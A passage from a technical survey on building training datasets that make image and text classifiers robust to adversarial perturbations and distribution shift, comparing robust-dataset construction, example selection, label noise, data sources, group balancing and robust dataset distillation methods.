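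The datasets worked on other networks to some extent. Images optimised with a ResNet-18 also made a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 more robust, though all three belong to the same family. On MNIST, a dataset optimised from one set of starting weights also helped networks that started from two other sets. Ten repetitions on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gave an average robust accuracy of 54.37% with a spread of 0.71 points, so the main result was not a chance outcome of one run. The clean accuracy listed for those repetitions is 97.29%, four points higher than an ordinary classifier's, and may be a misprint for 87.29%.

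The main advantage that Wu and colleagues claim over adversarial training is speed. Each round of their method includes a ten-step attack, so a pass through the data takes roughly as much computation as a pass of adversarial training. Most of the saving must therefore come from making fewer passes. Wu and colleagues exclude adversarial training from their comparison because it produces a classifier, not a dataset. But someone who needs only one network needs to know how robust the same ordinary classifier would become after two hours of adversarial fine-tuning, the time it takes to build the dataset.

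### How far the two papers disagree

The 0.00% in one paper and the 54.74% in the other are compatible because they are for different radii. Wu and colleagues' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 halved between 2/255 and 4/255. They give no result for 8/255, where it could easily be close to zero.

An appendix by Tsilivis and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it includes AutoAttack results at smaller ℓ2 radii of 64/255 and 128/255, which are almost exactly 0.25 and 0.5. The ranges below cover their four networks.

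| Dataset and training | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| adv-KIP, four networks | 0.00–6.20% | 0.69–31.41% | 0.00–8.56% |
| Published 2019 dataset, same four networks | 0.05–4.65% | 7.21–26.33% | 0.19–6.94% |
| Published 2019 dataset, fine-tuned ResNet-18 | 14.56% | – | – |
| 2019 recipe repeated by Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 12.37% | – | 19.49% |
| Three-level method, fine-tuned ResNet-18 | 26.79% | 59.52% | 27.35% |

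The adv-KIP dataset gave some real robustness, although the robustness at 8/255 was false. VGG11 trained on it kept 31.41% accuracy at the smaller ℓ2 radius, about three times as much as an ordinary ResNet-18 in Wu and colleagues' tests. But at each radius both papers tested, the three-level method scored well above the best adv-KIP network, so the choice of radius explains only part of the disagreement.

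The 2019 dataset is the best evidence for explaining the rest, because both groups tested the published copy with AutoAttack at 4/255. Wu and colleagues got 14.56%, while Tsilivis and colleagues got between 0.05% and 4.65% with their four networks. The images and the attack were the same, so the difference must come from the networks or how the researchers trained them.

Augmentation probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues, who point out that Tsilivis and colleagues used none, measured its effect on their own version of the dataset. Without augmentation, their ResNet-18 had 4.27% robust accuracy at 4/255, close to the best of the four networks. With random flips and crops, it had 12.37%, close to Wu and colleagues' result. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, augmentation raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49%, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.82% to 81.79%. Nearly all of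 the effect came from the crops, and adding random colour changes made little difference.

Li and colleagues trained on the 2019 dataset from scratch, while Wu and colleagues used it to fine-tune an ordinary classifier, and their results were only about two points apart. This suggests that the starting weights matter little for that dataset. Assuming the same of the three-level method would be risky, because its optimiser shaped the images around a classifier that had already had standard training. The 2019 images were made without assuming any particular starting weights for the new network.

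The two methods differ in several other ways. The kernel behind the adv-KIP dataset describes an infinitely wide, fully connected network, which is a poor model of a ResNet. Wu and colleagues optimised their images with the same architecture that they tested. Their clean accuracies suggest that they also built a separate dataset for each radius, while Tsilivis and colleagues appear to have used a dataset built for 8/255 throughout. The ResNet20 that did so badly also has only about a fortieth as many weights as a ResNet-18.

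### What remains unexplained

Adversarial training and adv-KIP both use PGD to find attacks and gradient descent to resist them. Adversarial training, which changes the network's weights, also makes it robust to other attacks, but the robustness from adv-KIP, which changes the images, is mostly false. Tsilivis and colleagues raise the question of why the results differ, which neither paper answers. One possible reason is that adversarial training attacks the real network at every step, so masked gradients would have to keep making the attack fail throughout training. The adv-KIP optimiser attacks only the kernel classifier and has no control over what a real network does during 2,000 passes of training. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it.

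It is also unclear how much of the robustness of Wu and colleagues' networks came from the pictures and how much from the starting weights. An experiment could separate the two by training the same networks on four datasets of equal size: the original pictures, the 2019 dataset, an adv-KIP dataset and one from the three-level method. Each network would train from random weights and from an ordinary classifier's weights, with and without flips and crops, for both 50 and 2,000 passes. The experimenters would choose learning rates without using accuracy under PGD, then report accuracy under AutoAttack and Square Attack separately at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

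If networks trained from random weights on the three-level dataset kept most of the 54.74% at 2/255, the pictures themselves would be a source of real robustness at small radii. If they did no better than networks trained on the 2019 dataset, the method would be a way to fine-tune existing networks, not a general way to store robustness in data. The runs on the original pictures would show how much false robustness long training can produce without rewriting the pictures. As a further control, two hours of adversarial fine-tuning would show whether building a dataset saves anything.

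Later work has asked similar questions about far smaller datasets. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), for instance, uses AutoAttack to test synthetic sets with between one and 50 pictures per class. For full-size datasets, there are now better optimisation tools than either group had in 2022. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, computes the exact effect of the training data on the final network without storing every step. It saves the weights at a few points and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. For a run of T steps and a constant k that the user chooses, it stores on the order of k·logₖ T sets of weights and repeats training about 1 + logₖ T times. With k = 10 and 40,000 steps, it stores about 50 sets of weights instead of 40,000 and needs as much computation as between five and six training runs.

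Engstrom and colleagues also adjust the training routine so that small changes to the data have smoother effects, which makes these exact gradients useful. They used the combination for the opposite purpose to a robust dataset's, altering training data to harm the network. This lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier method had lowered it only to 91%. The approximations in earlier methods evidently missed most of the influence that training data can have, and the same could be true of the methods for robustness.

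Exact gradients would take much more computation than the three-level method. A few hundred updates to the images, each taking as much computation as five or six training runs, would take as much as well over a thousand runs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) suggests a compromise in which training is divided into a few segments and each is differentiated through separately. That method chooses weights for training examples, not pixel values, but the same idea could offer a middle option between differentiating through a single step and through a complete run.

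A more accurate optimiser might also exploit a weak attack more effectively. If the objective used ordinary PGD, exact gradients could produce images that mask gradients even more effectively than those from adv-KIP. Replacing the loss inside adv-KIP didn't prevent gradient masking, so the optimiser would probably need several kinds of attack, with regular checks by a gradient-free attack.

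## Choosing which examples fill the budget

A designer can also leave every picture or sentence unchanged and choose only which examples to keep, how to label them and how many to take from each class or source. Within a sample budget, the designer can remove examples, which makes the dataset smaller, or replace them, which keeps its size constant.

Selection, unlike editing, can break a misleading pattern only if enough of the original examples already go against it. In the earlier linear example, the average of the 10,000 weak features points to the wrong class in only about 3 examples out of 100,000. A designer choosing from 50,000 examples would find one or two of these. To make the average useless as a clue, the designer would have to choose examples that contradict it about as often as they agree with it, and so could keep only three or four.

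### Scoring pictures by how a network learns them

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, scored each training picture by how reliably a network classifies it during adversarial training. They call this score learning stability:

s(x) = (1/T) × (number of passes t in which the network classifies x + δ correctly)

Here T is the total number of passes through the data and δ is the attack on picture x in each pass. If the network classifies the attacked picture correctly in 40 of 160 passes, the score is 0.25. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially ten times on CIFAR-10, averaged each picture's rank over the runs, and called the lowest-ranked pictures low-quality. The rankings were similar for other architectures and training methods. Many of the low-quality pictures look ambiguous to a person, but wrong labels explain only some of them.

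They then removed pictures, lowest-ranked first, without replacing them, and trained new networks adversarially on the rest. As a control, they removed the same number at random.

A network trained on a selected subset needs to be compared with one trained on a random subset of the same size. Comparing it only with a network trained on the full dataset cannot separate the effect of which pictures were removed from the effect of having fewer pictures and, for a fixed number of passes, fewer gradient steps. The two subsets give the same number of both, so any difference between their networks must come from which pictures they contain or from chance. Training on several random subsets shows how large the chance differences are.

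Removing images at random quickly lowered robust accuracy. When the lowest-ranked images were removed first, ordinary PGD adversarial training lost less than one point with up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet removed. The table shows the results when Dong and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 20% of CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training method and radius | Clean accuracy, all pictures | Clean accuracy, best 80% | Robust accuracy, all pictures | Robust accuracy, best 80% |
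|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

The gains in robust accuracy, from 0.12 to 1.45 points, are too small to justify removal as a defence, and Dong and colleagues do not recommend it. Elsewhere they report 48.58% for TRADES at 8/255 on all the pictures, 0.4 points higher than in the table, so chance could account for some of the gains. The comparison with random removal is better evidence that some pictures contribute almost nothing to robustness.

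The benefit shrank as the networks got larger, and for WideResNet-34-10, removing the lowest-ranked fifth of the pictures lowered robust accuracy. Larger networks can apparently learn something useful from pictures that smaller ones cannot.

### Overfitting and the loss of clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test pictures late in training, which researchers call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, this decline disappeared when Dong and colleagues removed about 30% of the pictures for PGD training or 50% for TRADES, again starting with the lowest-ranked. Removing the same number at random left a clear decline, so the improvement depended on which pictures were removed. Stopping training early also avoids most of the decline and doesn't require ten scoring runs.

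Dong and colleagues suggest that attacks can turn an ambiguous picture into a plausible picture of another class. Training then teaches the network to give that picture its original label, which makes it worse at recognising the other class. They tested this by fine-tuning a robust network on attacks aimed mainly at the class "airplane". Robust accuracy on airplanes was much lower than after similar training aimed at other classes. When they used only high-ranked pictures, the difference was insignificant.

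They also report that removing low-ranked pictures reduces the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, which they measure as the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training. With only the best 10% of the pictures, the gap almost vanished. But in three of the four settings in the table, removal lowered the clean accuracy of adversarial training. Where the gap shrank in those settings, standard training must have lost even more clean accuracy. Standard training benefits from hard pictures, and it gave higher clean accuracy on the low-ranked half of CIFAR-10 than on the high-ranked half.

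The choice of attack can reverse a conclusion about selection. Under PGD, training on the full dataset appeared to give about two points more robust accuracy than training on the best 80%, but this advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. The problem is clearer with GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images on which an attack can fool the model in a few steps. GAIRAT scored higher than ordinary adversarial training under ten-step PGD (59.51% versus 52.07%) but lower under AutoAttack (32.34% versus 48.12%).

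These results show that adversarial training can work nearly as well with 30,000 well-chosen pictures as with all 50,000. None of them solves the formal problem, because the final networks still need adversarial training. Yang and colleagues' rule for choosing examples in each pass does not solve it either.

### Robust sentences

In *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023) selected text examples and then used standard training. To sort the examples, they first trained BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune for classification, in the ordinary way. During this training, they attacked the numerical representation of the words in each example and recorded the loss after every pass. They called examples robust if their loss under attack was low and steady, non-robust if it was high, and "swing" if it varied most.

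They then trained a new model on half of the data, chosen from one of these groups. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and QQP contains pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing.

| Training data | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | QQP, clean | QQP, attacked |
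|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% |
| Most robust half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| Most swing half | 91.6% | 17.2% | 88.9% | 20.6% |
| Most non-robust half | 93.1% | 4.7% | 86.2% | 18.3% |

On SST-2, training on the most robust half of the examples nearly quadrupled accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On QQP, it raised accuracy under attack by eight points but lowered clean accuracy by almost 15. Zheng and colleagues say that training on this half also beat FreeLB, an adversarial training method, on QQP. It did beat the 27.4% they list for FreeLB beside that result, but their main comparison gives FreeLB 36.4% on the same task and attack.

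The three halves in the study are the same size, so differences in their results must come from which examples they contain. But the study doesn't include a randomly chosen half, so it doesn't show how an average half would perform. Another comparison partly makes up for this by using the half with a low and steady loss on unmodified examples. Accuracy under attack was then 12.7% on SST-2 and 14.5% on QQP. Easy examples alone therefore don't explain the gain, and how examples respond to attack also matters.

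A random half with matching class counts would also rule out class imbalance as a simpler explanation. Of the ten highly robust SST-2 sentences that Zheng and colleagues print, nine are positive, while all ten of the non-robust ones are negative. If the full halves are similarly imbalanced, a model trained on one of them may favour one answer. An attack could not change the output of a model that always gave the same answer, so its accuracy under attack would equal that answer's share of the test set. The low clean accuracy on QQP would be consistent with a mild form of this problem, although the study does not confirm it.

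### Softer labels for the robust half

Zheng and colleagues got much better results by keeping every example. They thought that the model memorised robust examples before it had learned their robust features, so they kept it from becoming too confident about them. One of their methods was label smoothing, which replaces a label y with

(1 − α)·y + α/C

where C is the number of classes and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They used α = 0.8. With two classes, the correct one gets a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4.

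A designer could satisfy the strict condition by storing these weights as ordinary labels, because the sentences, their number and the training procedure would all stay the same. When Zheng and colleagues smoothed the labels of the most robust half, accuracy under attack rose from 6.1% to 41.4% on SST-2 and from 20.8% to 44.5% on QQP, and clean accuracy rose slightly on both. Smoothing the least robust half raised accuracy under attack to only 7.1% and 24.2%, so the choice of examples was responsible for most of the gain.

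These results need a stronger test. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four topics, the same method raised accuracy under TextFooler from 14.7% to 79.4% and tripled the attack's average number of queries. TextFooler uses the model's confidence to choose which words to replace. Training with labels of 0.6 and 0.4 keeps that confidence low, which may weaken the attack's signal even if the model still depends on fragile clues. Testing the model on adversarial sentences made for another model would be a simple way to check this.

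### Wrong labels

Wrong labels in a dataset can make a network vulnerable to attack, as Nakkiran's 2019 experiment (described in the case for changing the data) showed. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general version of this result. Researchers call this kind of overfitting benign because networks can often memorise wrong labels with little loss of test accuracy. The paper showed that it can still make them much more vulnerable to attack.

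Suppose all inputs fall into k small balls of radius ρ, each equally likely and containing only one class. Someone flips each training label with probability η, and a classifier fits all m training labels perfectly. If

m ≥ (k/η) · ln(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker with a radius of 2ρ can fool the classifier on every input. With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough. Each ball then contains 7.6 wrong labels on average, and the chance that any ball has none is at most 5%. Any input is within 2ρ of a mislabelled example in its own ball, and the classifier has learned to get that example wrong. Clean accuracy can remain almost perfect, because the classifier may be wrong only at those exact points.

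*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly concludes that the adversarial risk of models that fit noise can become extremely large even when the true function is robust.

Sanyal and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST with some labels assigned at random. As the share of random labels grew, error under PGD rose much faster than ordinary test error. With 15% random labels, a standard network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. Adversarial training evidently avoids fitting some wrong labels, but randomising 15% of MNIST's labels makes more than 6,000 of them wrong, so the adversarially trained network must still have learned most of the errors.

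*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removed the assumption about separate balls, but its theorem can require impossibly many examples, which they estimate at more than 10⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST at a radius of 0.2. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that some classifiers can fit a very large noisy dataset and remain robust, so the damage seen in practice must depend on how real networks learn.

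Experiments by Paleka and Sanyal suggest that correcting ordinary annotation mistakes would not make a network much more robust. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong. On both datasets, human errors did less harm under PGD attacks than the same number of random errors. On CIFAR-10, a network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. They suggest that people mostly mislabel unusual pictures, which have few neighbours for an attacker to exploit. Sanyal and colleagues agree that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

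More detailed labels may help more. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 narrow classes into a smaller number of broad ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the broad labels and another on the narrow ones, then added up the second network's scores within each broad class. The second network made fewer errors under PGD at every radius they tested. Both networks trained on the same images, so the improvement came from the labels, although someone had to supply the extra information. Xiong and colleagues also list finer labels among the changes that may improve robustness, because such labels let a network learn more compact groups of similar examples.

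### Choosing sources

Where the pictures come from matters most under natural distribution shift, when a network trained or tested on one collection meets unmodified pictures from another. The new pictures might be sketches, paintings or objects seen from odd angles. Networks with higher accuracy on the standard test usually do better on these too, so researchers use a measure that removes this effect. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define the effective robustness of a network f as

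ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β predicts acc₂ from acc₁ based on the results of ordinary ImageNet networks. Most of these networks lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built like ImageNet's. A network that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it loses only six points, as CLIP models do, it scores 69%, and its effective robustness is six points.

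Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. Higher effective robustness therefore indicates a change in the content of the data or something else about the training, not just in the number of examples.

Fang and colleagues used this measure to test whether CLIP's robustness to natural shifts comes from its use of captions. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained some models on the captions and others on the class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, so captions alone did not help. They also trained a model on 15 million Flickr pictures without captions, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them with simple class labels. Its average accuracy on shifted tests was 18.8%, close to the 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same pictures with captions. They conclude that CLIP's robustness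 comes almost entirely from the range of pictures in its training data.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) used six web collections to test whether combining sources would combine their strengths. No single collection was best on every test. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on objects in unusual positions.

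They then replaced part of one collection with pictures from another while keeping the total at 15 million. Mixing equal numbers of pictures from Flickr and LAION, a large web collection, gave an effective robustness between those of the two sources, and changing the ratio moved the result smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pictures gave almost the same trend as the 15-million mixture. These results favour choosing the best source for the expected shift over adding variety for its own sake. In Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison of existing models, described in the case for more data, the source of the data also mattered.

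Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two models trained on separate sources gave nearly the same robustness trend as training one model on an equal mixture of those sources. A designer can therefore save computation by estimating the robustness of a new mixture before training on it.

Researchers disagree about whether such data teach general robustness or simply include pictures like those in the tests. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's advantage does not extend to synthetic shifts, and that part of its training data overlaps more with the natural tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that varying the share of artistic renditions in CLIP's training data changed effective robustness on renditions and sketches but hardly affected it on natural photographs.

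By contrast, *Feature contamination* (2024) and *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) both cite experiments in which CLIP stayed largely robust after researchers removed training pictures similar to the test pictures. This is compatible with the opposing finding if similar pictures account for part of the gain. Adding similar pictures is a sensible use of the budget when the designer knows what shift to expect, but it is less useful against unknown shifts. None of these experiments tested robustness to an attacker.

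### Balancing groups

A dataset can also be misleading because some combinations of object and background are rare. Suppose it has 4,500 pictures of boats on water, 4,500 of trucks on roads, 500 of boats on trailers and 500 of trucks on ferries. A network that classifies by background alone is right 90% of the time but gets every picture in the two rare groups wrong.

Balancing by subsampling keeps 500 pictures from each group and removes the other 8,000. The background then no longer predicts the vehicle, so the network has to use the vehicle itself. Selection can break this correlation because the dataset contains enough exceptions to it, unlike the weak features in the linear example. A random subset of 2,000 would contain about 900 pictures from each common group and 100 from each rare one, so a network trained on it could still use the background as a shortcut. Comparing training on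 the balanced and random subsets separates the effect of balance from the effect of having less data. Balancing at the original size would require 2,000 more pictures in each rare group, either new ones or copies, which add no new boats or trucks.

Distributionally robust pruning tries to limit the damage to the worst-off group when a dataset has to shrink. In its general form, the designer chooses a subset S of at most k examples that will

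minimise over S: max over groups g of error_g(S)

where error_g(S) is the error on group g after training on S. Solving this exactly would take a training run for every candidate subset. A simpler rule first trains a network on all the data, then gives each class a share of the budget in proportion to its error on held-out examples. If three classes have errors of 5%, 10% and 25%, a budget of 8,000 gives them 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. The designer can then pick at random within each class. For a more elaborate score, the right control is a random subset with the same number from each class, since the class sizes alone may account for the benefit.

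A network can improve on its worst group and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Even if it no longer relies on water and roads, it may still rely on faint patterns in the boats and trucks themselves, which small perturbations can change.

### Hard examples and rare cases

Removing hard examples can raise a network's average robustness while making it less robust on unusual inputs. Suppose a rare type of input makes up 1% of the test set. If removal lowers robust accuracy on that type by 30 percentage points and raises it by half a point on everything else, the average still rises by about 0.2 points. That is similar to the gains from PGD training in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Neither they nor Zheng and colleagues report accuracy on rare types separately.

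There is good reason to expect such harm, because a filter that removes whatever adversarial training finds hard will tend to remove rare examples that standard training could have used. Sanyal and colleagues measured how much a network's success on a training picture depends on having seen that picture. This dependence is high for unusual pictures, and it was higher than average for the pictures that adversarially trained networks got wrong. Some of those pictures closely resembled test pictures that the same networks also got wrong, although standard networks classified both correctly. The large loss of clean accuracy that Zheng and colleagues reported on QQP is consistent with this.

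The same experiments also give a reason to remove these examples. If adversarial training fails to learn them anyway, leaving them out may reduce accuracy only slightly, and Dong and colleagues found that keeping them can even do harm. With PGD training at 12/255, removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and slightly raised robust accuracy. But clean accuracy did not improve in their other three settings.

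A designer cannot tell from learning difficulty alone whether a picture is rare or mislabelled. Paleka and Sanyal found that the pictures people mislabel also tend to be unusual, so a filter based on difficulty will catch both. A person can check the hardest pictures, correct the wrong labels and keep the rare examples. This takes more work than deleting all the hardest pictures, but it suits a dataset meant for many users, because some of them will train larger networks, which may learn from pictures that smaller ones cannot.

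## Robust datasets of a few hundred images

Dataset distillation replaces a training set with a far smaller set of synthetic images, from which a new network should learn almost as well as from the original. Researchers usually allow between 1 and 50 images per class, which for CIFAR-10 gives 10 to 500 images instead of 50,000. Distilling for robustness is therefore the same problem as improving a training set of fixed size, but with at least 99% fewer images. The three-level method optimised 5,000 images, ten times as many as the largest of these distilled sets contains.

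### What distillation methods match

The first distillation method, from 2018, trained a network on the synthetic pictures, measured its loss on the original data and changed the pictures to lower that loss. This requires computing a gradient through the whole training run, which is as impractical here as for full-size datasets. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) describes three common ways around this problem.

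Gradient matching compares the two datasets one training step at a time. It changes the synthetic set S to minimise

Σₜ D( ∇L_S(θₜ), ∇L_T(θₜ) )

where L_S and L_T are the losses on the synthetic and original data, and D is a distance between gradients. Matching single steps can miss effects that build up over a long run.

Trajectory matching covers longer stretches. The designer first trains a network on the original data and saves its weights θₜ after every pass. A second network starts from θₜ, takes N steps on the synthetic pictures, and should end up near the weights that the first network reached M passes later:

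‖θˢₜ₊ₙ − θₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θₜ₊ₘ − θₜ‖²

The result is 0 if the second network reaches the target exactly and 1 if it ends as far from the target as it began. The best-known version is MTT.

Distribution matching adjusts the synthetic images until a network's internal features have the same statistics on them as on the originals. It takes less computation than methods that follow training, but accuracy on large datasets is often lower.

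### Small sets without a robustness goal

In *DD-RobustBench*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2024) tested nine distillation methods designed only for clean accuracy. For most methods, they trained a simple network of three convolutional blocks from random weights. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack. IDM is a distribution-matching method.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
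|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 originals | 84.45% | 41.76% | 12.44% | 0.49% |
| MTT, 10 | 45.74% | 29.25% | 16.41% | 3.88% |
| MTT, 500 | 70.45% | 40.12% | 17.41% | 1.31% |
| IDM, 10 | 46.14% | 32.28% | 20.82% | 6.98% |
| IDM, 500 | 67.82% | 42.21% | 21.92% | 3.57% |

Wu, Du and colleagues conclude that distilled datasets generally give more robust networks than the originals, and that smaller sets are often better than larger ones. They base this mainly on the drop rate, which is the share of its clean accuracy that a network loses under attack:

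(clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

At 2/255, the drop rate is 64% for 10 MTT images, 75% for 500 and 85% for the full dataset. But this measure favours inaccurate networks. A classifier that labels every image "frog" is right 10% of the time with or without an attack, so its drop rate is zero. Ratios are still common in this field. *BEARD* (2024), another benchmark for distilled data, also ranks methods partly by a robustness ratio.

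The results for robust accuracy itself are more mixed. With 500 pictures, all nine methods beat the full dataset at 2/255, but only two did at 1/255. At 4/255 none of them reached 4%, well below the accuracy of a classifier that always answers "frog". Smaller sets did not always do better. The accuracy of D4M, which generates its pictures with a diffusion model, rose from 7.88% with 10 pictures to 21.77% with 500 at 2/255. On the full ImageNet, a method called SRe2L had 0.07% accuracy under PGD with 50 images per class, compared with 2.65% for the original data.

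Some ordinary design choices had large effects on robust accuracy. At 10 images per class, adding random mirror images to a gradient-matching method raised robust accuracy at 2/255 from 16.00% to 21.76%, while random crops raised it only to 16.73%. Some methods also pack several shrunken pictures into each stored image and enlarge them for training. Going from four pictures per image to 16 left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at about 61%, but cut robust accuracy from 20.53% to 8.91%. IDM packs four, so its 500 stored images contain 2,000 small pictures, although a budget measured in images counts them as 500.

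### Distilling from a more robust network

An obvious way to add robustness is to distil from an adversarially trained network. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this with SRe2L, which trains a network on the original data, optimises new pictures to reproduce statistics recorded inside the network, and labels them with the network's predicted probabilities. They used 10 images per class on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Switching to an adversarially trained network reduced clean accuracy from 42.42% to 12.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 9.96%, no better than guessing. The 2019 recipe of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded with an adversarially trained network, but it produced 50,000 pictures. Xue and colleagues suspect that a very small dataset magnifies the distortions that adversarial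 training introduces.

Their own method, GUARD, makes the first network more robust without attacking it. For a perturbation of length at most ρ, the loss under attack is roughly bounded by

ℓ(x) + ρ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + ½ρ²λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest curvature of the loss around the picture, or how quickly its gradient can change as the picture moves. GUARD estimates this curvature by comparing the gradients at two nearby points, and trains the network on

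ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is the direction of the gradient, h is the distance between the two points and λ is the weight of the penalty. One training step took 0.007 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for distillation with adversarial training built in.

GUARD leaves out the middle term of the bound, the gradient term. Xue and colleagues justify this by assuming that the loss is convex in the image and that its gradient is small near the optimum. This is doubtful for deep networks, and for small attacks the gradient term usually matters more than the curvature term, because halving ρ halves the former but quarters the latter. Penalising curvature nevertheless worked better in their experiment. With 10 images per class, accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.69% for GUARD, at most 16.87% when they penalised the gradient instead, and 4.99% for plain SRe2L.

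GUARD compares less favourably with other methods. Plain MTT, which is not designed for robustness, reached 33.72% on the same test with about the same clean accuracy as GUARD. With 50 images per class, GUARD was ahead by 42.47% to 35.46%. The two methods used different networks, which may explain part of either gap. All these results are for a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and some of them look wrong. With 100 images per class, GUARD's accuracy was 64.84% under AutoAttack but 57.50% under PGD, which should be the weaker attack. One CIFAR-10 network was more accurate under PGD (46.88%) than on clean images (30.95%).

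A dataset made with SRe2L can also be larger than its number of pictures suggests, because each picture can have many labels. Xue and colleagues generated labels over 300 training passes, with new predicted probabilities for each altered view of a picture. A set of 100 pictures can therefore come with 30,000 labels, which may hold much of the useful information.

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, started from trajectory matching instead. They first recorded a network's weights during adversarial training and distilled images so that training on them would reproduce the same weight trajectory. On CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class, this lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 5.55% to 4.80% and clean accuracy by almost five points. They found that the weights change more from epoch to epoch in adversarial training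 than in standard training, and concluded that a few training steps on synthetic images cannot reproduce those changes.

Their method, MAT, smooths the path by recording a moving average of the weights:

θ̄ₜ = α·θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)·θₜ

With α = 0.99, for example, each new set of weights contributes 1% to the average. Matching this smoother path raised robust accuracy to 11.85% and brought clean accuracy back to 53%. Averaging without adversarial training gave only 7.03% robust accuracy, so both were necessary. Some of the benefit carried over to other networks. Lai and colleagues distilled the MAT and MTT sets with a simpler network, but a ResNet-18 trained on one image per class still had 7.06% robust accuracy with MAT's images, compared with 2.07% with MTT's.

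Using more images made MAT's networks more accurate but less robust. As the number of images per class rose from 1 to 10 to 50, clean accuracy rose from 35.96% to 53.04% to 62.86%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 14.33% to 11.85% to 10.72%. The only AutoAttack result is 12.21%. Its caption lists 10 images per class, but the clean accuracy beside it matches the result for 1 image per class. All these accuracies under attack are only slightly better than the 10% a network would get by always giving the same answer. Adversarial training with stronger attacks of 6/255 or 8/255 lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

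### Attacking the synthetic pictures

ROME and C²R generate attacks during distillation itself. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ROME is Forged in Adversity*, base ROME on the information-bottleneck principle, which holds that a network's internal representation should keep what it needs to predict the label and discard the rest. The discarded part would ideally include the details that attackers exploit. ROME's objective has one term for accuracy and one for robustness. The second term compares, for each class c, the average representation of the clean synthetic pictures with that of the attacked ones:

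Σ_c ‖ mean e(x) − mean e(x̃) ‖²

where e(x) is the representation of a clean picture and e(x̃) that of its attacked version. Zhou and colleagues report improvements of up to nearly 40% under white-box attacks and nearly 35% under black-box ones, but on a robustness ratio of their own, not in robust accuracy.

Averaging a feature over a class can hide the damage from an attack. Suppose the feature has the values 1 and 3 on two pictures, and the attack changes them to −1 and 5. Both averages are 2, so the penalty is zero even though each value has moved by 2. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues object to this averaging. They also object to treating all attacked pictures alike, because some are much closer to being misclassified than others. Their method, C²R, tries to fix both problems.

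### The robust margin

C²R is built around the robust margin. Let f_k(x) be a network's raw score for class k, and y the correct class. The robust margin of a picture is

m(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ f_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ) ]

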